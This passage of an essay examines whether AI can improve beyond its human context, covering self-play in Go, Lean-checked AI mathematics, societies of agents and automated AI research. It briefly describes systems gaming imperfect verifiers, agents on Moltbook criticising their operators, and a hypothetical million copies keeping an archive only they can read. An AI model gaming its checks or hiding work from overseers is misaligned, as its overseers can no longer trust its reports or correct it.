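*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Suppose the network gave two moves 50 percent each and predicted a result of 0.2. The search then gave the moves 80 and 20 percent, and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the second is 0.69. If the network had also given the moves 80 and 20 percent, the second term would have been 0.50, the lowest it can be in this case. The last term penalises large values of the network's internal numbers, *θ*, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance details of particular games.

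The better network guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from. This isn't circular, because the search uses computing time to find stronger moves and the network doesn't determine who wins. If the network overrates a kind of position, it will lose games it predicted it would win, and training will correct the error. Silver and colleagues also made each new version play 400 games against the best one so far, and it had to win more than 55 percent of them before it could take over producing the training games.

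The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it then won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. On the rating scale in the table, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

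| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

The researchers also trained an identical network to copy expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences on its own, and later dropped some of them for new ones. It was surprisingly slow to understand ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

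### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built in. The program had the exact rules, so its search could compute exactly which position each move would lead to, and it had a method of scoring finished games. The network's design matched the square grid of the board, and the training treated rotated and reflected positions as equivalent. People had also borrowed the network's general design from image recognition, tuned the search and paid for the chips.

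Players often stop before settling every boundary, and human scoring rules don't produce a definite score for such positions. The researchers therefore trained the program with stricter rules that can score any position.

In a sense, AlphaGo Zero was Heylighen's brain in a vat. It became superhuman without any contact with the outside world during training, because the rules of Go determine the best move in every position and finding that move takes only computation. Kelly's objection that a simulation always leaves something out doesn't apply, since a game of Go played in simulation has everything a real game has. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a closed system can far exceed the people who built it, but it shows this only for subjects whose answers follow from rules that someone can write down.

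*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi without adding special knowledge of either game. A later program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so it didn't need the rules to look ahead. It matched earlier systems at Go, chess and shogi, and learned Atari video games. But it still practised on working games that people had made, and those games supplied the score.

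### Tasks that get harder as the learner improves

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games never become too easy. Most other tasks don't get harder as the learner improves, so a person or a program has to make them harder.

POET, a program that researchers at Uber built in 2019, made its own obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It altered courses to make new ones with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground, and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moved walkers between courses. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee, which worked well enough that training stopped improving it. POET moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up, and when it returned to flat ground it was faster than before.

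Walkers failed some of the hardest courses whether they trained on them directly or on a planned series of courses leading up to them. Training that looks efficient can therefore miss skills that turn out to be necessary. But POET could only vary the few kinds of obstacle its designers had included, so it could widen a gap indefinitely but couldn't invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a door.

Programming offers far more variety. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model both sets problems and solves them. Each problem concerns a short program, its input and its output, with one of the three missing. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. A computer then runs the code to check the answer. If the model solves a proposed problem in a share *s* of its attempts,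 the reward for having proposed it is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and nothing if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves gets none. As the model improves, old problems stop producing a reward, so it has to propose harder ones.

On tests of programming and mathematics, the resulting model did slightly better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems from people. Larger models gained more from the method than small ones. However, "Zero" refers only to the later training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people had written the programming language used to check its answers. The model is a much weaker case of a system starting from nothing than AlphaGo Zero, though its skills are more widely useful.

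Other developers have tried to generate whole worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move through for a few minutes. The model predicts each new image from the earlier ones and the agent's actions, using patterns learned from video rather than programmed physics. It can generate endless scenes for an agent to practise in, such as warehouses and hillsides, but as with other simulations, the agent may learn to depend on the simulation's errors. Genie 3 also has no built-in test of success, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won. If the task is to put a box on a shelf, something else has to judge whether the agent did it.

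Office work has the same difficulty, and an industry now deals with it. Companies build working copies of software such as spreadsheets and customer databases, then pay accountants, lawyers and doctors to write realistic tasks for AI agents, with detailed marking schemes. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the next year. Supplying this human context is expensive, but each environment can be used for millions of attempts, so the experts' time goes much further than it would if they marked each answer themselves.

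AI systems increasingly help with this work too. Genewein and colleagues count it as a form of recursive self-improvement when models create or select training data for their successors, and think this is plausibly happening already. As with any text that models write, the gain depends on picking out the good data, and no field allows a more reliable check than mathematics.

### Lean and the mathematics of 2026

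Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes fails. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument needed corrections and eventually ran to more than 500 pages, so few people could judge whether it was right.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates this kind of checking. An author writes out the definitions, the theorem and a proof in steps so small that a computer can test each one. A small central program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so the author's reputation and the argument's persuasiveness don't affect the result. Lean checked Helfgott's proof in November 2026.

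Lean can identify an AI system's successful proofs, much as the final score identifies the winner in Go, and developers train the system on those proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with a version of the AlphaGo Zero method and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A model that can translate its own arguments into Lean can check its own work. Until recently this was impractical, because nearly all mathematics is written in ordinary prose and experts took a very long time to translate it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026, Meta released an automatic translation of 26 textbooks that was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts agreed that it worked. By November,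 the same translation took 30 hours.

Later results went far beyond school competitions. On October 6, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had solved 63 percent of them completely and special cases of another 27 percent. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly one in seventeen. That success rate is remarkable when a check can pick out the correct answers, but would be nearly useless without one.

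Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. Waves, such as ripples on a pond, can come together and become very intense at one point. The conjecture holds that this intense focusing can't last, so the waves are much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved it for waves on a flat surface in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on October 18, using a new equation it constructed for the purpose, and had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

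The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the study of waves. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

To avoid choosing only flattering examples, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

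A problem that is mentioned often is well known but not necessarily hard, and some of the solutions came from people who had a lot of help from AI. But many able people have usually tried and failed to solve famous problems. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The AI systems' success therefore didn't come mainly from finding counterexamples, which would have been less impressive because a single case is enough to disprove a general statement.

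The results in mathematics count against the limit claim. These models had the same published papers as everyone else, and they solved problems that the profession had left open for decades. Some results also didn't need a large society of machines. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out thousands of agents.

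It is less clear that the models improved themselves. People designed them and trained them on human mathematics, and a proof about waves does not improve the system that found it. AlphaGo Zero is still a clearer example of a system improving itself. The new proofs are better evidence that a single system can go far beyond the people around it.

### How much the proofs owe to people

The October solutions drew on specific human inventions as well as general knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that developed it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". The model relied on a trick that someone had to invent, but applied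 it in ways the inventor had missed.

Lean proofs also rest on human definitions. They usually build on Mathlib, a shared library in which volunteers have written out thousands of concepts and theorems. Lean can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are counting numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0. These conventions simplify proofs, but they can lead a careless translator to state an easier theorem than the one on paper.

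Leech and colleagues pointed out that, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. They reported that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. In a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By then it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Such errors are ordinary in advanced mathematics, but they show what happens when results lack a formal check.

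A person must compare the one-page statement with the original problem, but this is a small task, much easier than reading a 500-page proof. AI is also taking over some of the work on the library. Axiom Math has translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result that fills tens of thousands of pages and that no one person had fully understood. In the process, the company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

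Choosing what to prove may be harder to automate. A machine could fill a library with correct theorems about sums of large numbers, and Lean would accept every one. Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty doesn't solve this, because a difficult problem can still be pointless. For the October release, the model worked on problems that mathematicians already cared about.

OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but was confident that people who understood the new ideas would find some. Aaronson added that AI might also do the understanding and applying. A verifier doesn't rule that out, but a proof checker can't measure how well AI understands or applies a result.

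### When the world has to answer

Logic alone cannot determine whether a new drug damages the liver. As Kelly said, someone has to do the experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) adds that an experiment's result may be noisy and often answers only part of the question, whereas a computer can check a proof almost instantly and at negligible cost. Even so, AI systems have proposed several biomedical findings that laboratories later confirmed.

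In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up analysis and writing, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking results.

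These are people's own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them. A longer backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a laboratory with a hundred ideas and time to test ten will probably learn more than one with only ten ideas, provided it can pick out promising ones. The survey covers scientists who use AI as an assistant, so it is little evidence of what a system running its own laboratory could do. But it does show the bottleneck moving where one would expect from Kelly's argument about experiments.

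If AI could judge ideas accurately before anyone tested them, experiments would matter less. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on a study of whether it can, in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automatic judges, including the best available models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on their ratings did up to 27 percent better and came close to the consistency of human reviewers.

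That makes an easy substitute for a reviewer, but a reviewer's rating doesn't verify an idea. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over new ones. A system trained on their ratings might therefore do worst on the surprising ideas that science most needs.

The evidence from games, mathematics and laboratories suggests that bootstrapping goes far where results can be checked quickly and accurately. Speed matters because a system that learns by trial and error may need millions of trials. At one game a day, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games would have taken about 80,000 years.

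Accurate tests matter more as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a test passes 95 percent of the true ones. The table shows the results for three rates of passing false ones.

| False hypotheses that pass | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of accepted ones that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
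| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| None | 95 | 0 | 100% |

If a model trains on the ideas that the first test accepts, most of what it learns from will be wrong. The calculation also makes that test look more reliable than it is, because it treats errors as random. A system rewarded for passing will tend to find the kinds of false answers the test accepts and produce more of them.

Many useful subjects, including AI research, fall between Go and medicine in how easily results can be checked. Checking a weather forecast takes a few days but little effort, since the forecast only has to be compared with the weather that follows. A computer can test whether a program gives the right outputs, but it is much worse at judging whether another programmer will be able to maintain the code.

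A system might also improve the verifier. Automatic translation into Lean did this for mathematics by allowing strict checks of arguments that only experts could read before. In biology, a better simulation of a cell could serve a similar purpose once someone had checked it against real cells. With enough measurements, the gain can be very large. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, while determining it in a laboratory can take months. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

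## Groups of AI agents and the growth of a machine culture

In their 2026 essay, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that no great rise in intelligence has ever come from one mind improving itself. In their account, each past rise came from a new kind of group. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people pass on more than any of them could work out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.

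Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of agents, later trillions. One person might direct many agents, and one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and each copy could do the same with its own part. Evans and colleagues compare this growth to that of a city. They say policies meant to stop a single runaway mind may be aimed at a technology that will never exist. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, and suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software.

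The history is weaker support than it seems. Human brains tripled in size before any of the leaps that involved writing, and apes raised in human homes could make little use of the culture around them, so individual minds mattered as well as groups. Past groups also consisted of people, who can't copy themselves or enlarge their own brains, so we can learn little from their record about minds that can do both.

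### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them worked on, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built from the same base models.

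Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the working: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another point of view, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. While rewriting a sentence, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a phrase and then rejected it for adding an idea that was not in the original. Its working was longer than the ordinary model's, but after adjustment for length it was still 35 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers, 21 points more likely to include a shift of view and 19 points more likely to include a reconciliation. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

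To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. That is fairly good, but the debates had several speakers, and it is much less clear that a model's reasoning does. A person who says "wait, that can't be right" while doing a sum is checking their own work.

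Kim, Lai and colleagues then directly increased the amount of conversation in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model. They used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. They strengthened a feature for expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. (For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 problems normally, 54.8 percent with the feature strengthened, and 23.8 percent with it suppressed.

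Doubling a model's accuracy in this way is impressive, but debate may not be the reason. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per problem. In a statistical analysis, checking and three similar strategies explained less than half of the gain, but the analysis could not show that an exchange between points of view explained the rest.

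A training experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers in the right format, and its accuracy at Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning, although the researchers did not reward them. Models that first practised on written dialogues learned faster than models that practised on monologues about the same problems, with 38 percent accuracy against 28 percent early in training. The Qwen model that had practised on neither eventually caught up with the one that had practised on dialogues.

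Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of reasoning models on hard tasks. This overstates the evidence, which is correlational for the large models. The experiments that changed the amount of conversation used small models and mostly one arithmetic game.

Even if they are right about the cause, the result fits badly with their forecast. A debate inside DeepSeek-R1 takes place in one program built by one company. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether such a debate is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Either way, a single system can apparently get some of the benefits of a group on its own.

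### Gains and losses from adding agents

The network scientist Petter Holme replied to the essay in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, pointing out that groups can make people more foolish as well as more intelligent. Academic science gets less for its money than it used to, which suggests to Holme that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. Perhaps a surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge, and collective stupidity now cancels it out. People and AI agents would then both be stuck at about the same level.

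Holme does not claim to know this, and an exact balance at this moment would be a remarkable coincidence. The post's doubt about analogies is more useful. Commercial pressure could soon make groups of agents so unlike human society that human history would be a poor guide to them. Holme also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them, and the essay's three authors all belong to a Google research team.

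Researchers can avoid the analogy by measuring what groups of agents do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each set-up had the same tools, instructions and total amount of computing. On a financial analysis task that divides neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent.

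Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of a task, because the overhead of coordination then outweighed its benefits. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. Similarly, the *Palau*'s navigators caught their mistakes because someone examined each bearing before the team relied on it.

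When every agent in a group communicates with every other, the amount of communication grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this pattern in groups that all run on one model. Their performance typically rose at first as agents joined and then fell. In logical subjects, it could fall from the start. For example, the accuracy of one Llama model dropped by 27 percent between one agent and eight.

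These results support Holme's view that groups bring losses as well as gains, but not the idea that the two cancel out. The balance depends on the task and on who checks what. The results are also a severe test of Evans and colleagues' forecast, because Kim, Gu and colleagues held total computing constant, which left each team member with less. A growing society of agents would presumably have more computing as well as more members. The 45 percent threshold also applies to one task at a time, so as single agents improve, teams may become useful on harder tasks.

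### Culture as a way to self-improve

In Google DeepMind's report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein and colleagues use many of the same facts to argue that recursive self-improvement could take a social form. They describe three kinds, each named after a process in human evolution.

1. *Genetic* self-improvement changes a system's code, design or hardware. People could never edit their own genes quickly, but AI can revise its code in minutes.
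2. *Memetic* self-improvement produces things that save later effort, such as proofs, software tools, notes and training data. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, since its design stayed fixed while each round of games trained the next version.
3. *Cooperative* self-improvement comes from dividing up work. Specialists use fewer resources for the same result, and the savings pay for more agents and finer specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity, Genewein and colleagues remark, if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

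The argument from context depends on the assumption that a program can improve itself while its culture stays the same. If machines produce culture too, that assumption fails, and culture becomes one route to superintelligence. Machines might also organise themselves more easily than people do. Human organisations need layers of managers because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee.

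Genewein and colleagues do not claim that all of this is happening. They say that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, with the same model given different instructions, and that most of the gain comes from working in parallel. They also think self-improvement could stall if nobody can evaluate increasingly capable systems fast enough.

Evans and colleagues mention an extreme case in which every member of a group is a copy of the same agent. Developers already run small groups of this kind. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model. Suppose a company ran a million copies of its best model in its own data centres, where they divided up research, criticised one another's results and kept an archive that only they could read. This intelligence would be social,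 as Evans and colleagues claim, but a single company would own the model and the chips and could shut down every copy.

The dispersal claim would then fail for most practical purposes. Power would be concentrated in one institution, and the policies that Evans and colleagues dismiss would have something to regulate. Whether this happens depends on markets, laws and the cost of chips at least as much as on the nature of intelligence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will combine people and AI, and that others will consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper.

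### Whether agents build on earlier work

Memetic self-improvement requires agents to accumulate knowledge, not just exchange it. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simple learning programs. In one task, a program had to learn a sequence of goals on a grid while seeing only the squares in front of it. Each new generation could watch the best member of the previous one, but less and less often, so it had to finish on its own.

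Learning counted as accumulation only if the last of several generations beat a single program with as much experience as all of them combined. The last generation did this on the grid, in memorising digits and in finding a short route between cities. In one version of the digit task, programs that had learned from just one earlier generation beat a program that had trained for as long as five generations.

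Part of the explanation is that the lone program got stuck on a mediocre strategy early on. Resetting part of its network so that it had to relearn also helped. A new learner has the same advantage, so generations may help machines for a reason that has little to do with culture. The gains were also limited, and in one version of the route task they mostly levelled off after two generations.

When the programs learned the digit task by watching a nearly perfect demonstrator, they came to rely on copying and made less progress later. Similarly, in Rogers's model of human learning, copiers do well until too few people find things out for themselves.

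Language models can pass on lessons in words. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes ten generations of artificial players that played ten video games and left messages for their successors. The players improved in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though in two games some later generations did worse than earlier ones. A message could recommend only one of several good strategies, which sometimes steered successors away from another.

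The direction of change can also depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game where they could donate to one another. The better-performing half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5. It declined with GPT-4o, so passing on advice evidently does not guarantee that a culture improves.

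*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, a public website called EinsteinArena where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. The site provides an automatic verifier for each problem, the best solutions so far and a forum. By May 2026, two months after its launch, agents had improved on the best known result for 11 problems, though several of the improvements were tiny, in the sixth or seventh decimal place.

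One record concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions it is unknown. The best known arrangement there had 582 spheres for about 40 years, until researchers improved on it and DeepMind's AlphaEvolve then reached 593. On EinsteinArena, one group's agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. An agent called KawaiiCorgi found a better way to shrink the overlaps and noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were all close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to reach 604 spheres.

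This is cumulative culture in a fairly full sense, because a later agent started from someone else's unfinished work in the shared record and improved it. People still chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and repaired them when agents found flaws. Bianchi and colleagues did not compare the site with a single agent that had the same total computing, so how much the sharing contributed is unknown.

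### Interaction without influence on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in early 2026, had far more members, but they achieved far less. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put the number at about 2.6 million agents, which post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. Early reports were dramatic. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents founded a lobster-themed religion and started threads criticising their human operators.

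Li and colleagues looked for signs that the agents were influencing one another. The average topic of posts soon stabilized, but individual agents kept writing about different things. They did not adjust to the votes they received or become more like the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged. When the researchers checked whether agents agreed on which members mattered, the agents often referred to figures who did not exist.

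*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) offers a simple explanation: the agents hardly remember what they read. A typical agent starts up on a schedule, loads some files about its identity and tasks, and comes to the site as if for the first time, so what another agent told it yesterday can't change how it behaves. Moltbook therefore shows that millions of agents and constant conversation are not enough to build a culture, but it is weak evidence about agents with better memories.

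Even the examples of culture on the site mostly came from outside it. The agents that Lewis studied had learned from human texts how to trace sources, and nothing suggests that millions of other agents then refined the method.

EinsteinArena had a lasting record and a way of telling good work from bad, and Moltbook had little of either. *TerraLingua*, a simulated world, had a record but no score. Its agents had to find food, had limited lifespans and could leave written notes. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that later agents built on these notes and tried to set up rules and divide the work. However, an AI observer made these judgements, and notes can become more elaborate without becoming more useful.

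### A million copies and a hundred learners

Henrich's formula for human culture can be applied to a society of copied agents, but only as a rough thought experiment. Average skill falls by *α*, the loss in copying, and rises by *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), where *N* is the number of learners and *β* measures how much their results vary. Copying a program's files loses nothing, so *α* is zero and average skill rises whenever *N* is above 0.56. On paper, a single agent could keep improving, without the large population that Henrich thinks people need.

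But perfect copies are identical, so *β* is also zero and the formula gives no change. Any progress has to come from what the copies do differently afterwards, through chance, different tasks or different instructions. In the formula, the best of *N* learners is on average *β* ln *N* better than the group's average. If copies vary only a fraction *k* as much as independent learners, their best is *kβ* ln *N* ahead, the lead expected among *N*ᵏ independent learners.

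| How much a million copies vary, compared with independent learners | Equivalent number of independent learners |
|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000,000 |
| Half as much | 1,000 |
| A third as much | 100 |
| A tenth as much | about 4 |

Several experiments suggest that agents vary much less than one would expect from the size of their groups. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) estimates how many separate sources of information a group of agents provides. For four kinds of voting group on one reasoning test, the estimates were between 1.2 and 1.5. The most varied group was also the most accurate, at 87.5 percent compared with 81.3 percent for the least varied, though the two groups in between did not follow this pattern.

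Discussion between agents can reduce variety further. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares groups of agents that discussed their opinions with the same agents working alone. The groups ended up less diverse in 98 of 108 comparisons. Their opinions moved towards an extreme rather than the middle, often all on the same side. Hutchins's simulated networks went wrong in a similar way.

A company can duplicate everything one agent has learned without loss, but it can't combine what a thousand agents have learned separately just by copying files. The agents have to write down their discoveries for others to read, or the company has to train a new model on all their records, and either step can lose some of what they learned. If that happens, *α* is above zero again, though probably lower than for people learning to make kayaks.

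Developers can increase the variation on purpose. When *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) enlarged an existing simulation from 100 agents to 500, the simulation's realism score rose only from 81.8 to 82.0 percent, while its diversity score fell from 43 to 33. A new design that preserved the differences between agents scored 85.3 percent for realism with 500 agents and kept a diversity score of 57. Mixing models from several developers might also help, since they would be trained differently and might make different mistakes. If one company finds that kind of variety hard to produce, a mixed society would have an advantage over a million copies, and that advantage would support the dispersal claim better than an analogy with Sumer does.

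## Automated AI research as a test of self-improvement

A better training method, unlike a new proof, could improve the successor of the model that found it. AI research is therefore the most direct test of Good's argument. The leading AI companies now have their own models do much of this research, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on how well the models do it.

### What counts as the self

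The weights of Claude, Anthropic's language model, don't change while it writes code for the company. Anthropic uses the code to help train a different model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor without people. The company says that no system can do this yet and that such a system isn't inevitable.

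How much self-improvement is already happening depends on what counts as the self. A single Claude model hardly improves itself at all. The series of Claude models improves itself in part, with a great deal of help. Anthropic as a whole certainly improves itself, but so does a factory that makes better lathes for its own workshop, and that isn't an intelligence explosion. A reasonable way to test whether context limits self-improvement is to treat the models as the self and everything else as context, then trace where each input to a new model comes from.

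| Input | What AI contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Hypotheses, and whole series of experiments on a set problem | The choice of problem and most research directions |
| Code | Most of it | Goals, some review, and rescue when the code fails |
| Experiments | Running and monitoring them | Computing time, and human help with longer tasks |
| Chips | Programs that use them better | The chips themselves, electricity and money |
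| Data | Some writing and selection | Human text, users and measurements |
| Training environments | Some building and checking | Tasks and marking schemes from paid professionals |
| Judgement | Reviews and suggested next steps | Priorities, and decisions about what to trust, train and release |

AI supplies most of the code and none of the chips. People and AI share the other inputs, in proportions that are changing quickly.

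### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

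In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

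Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, was 51 percent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So the models could help to catch mistakes, but it would be premature to let them make all the decisions.

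OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

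In November the company published OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

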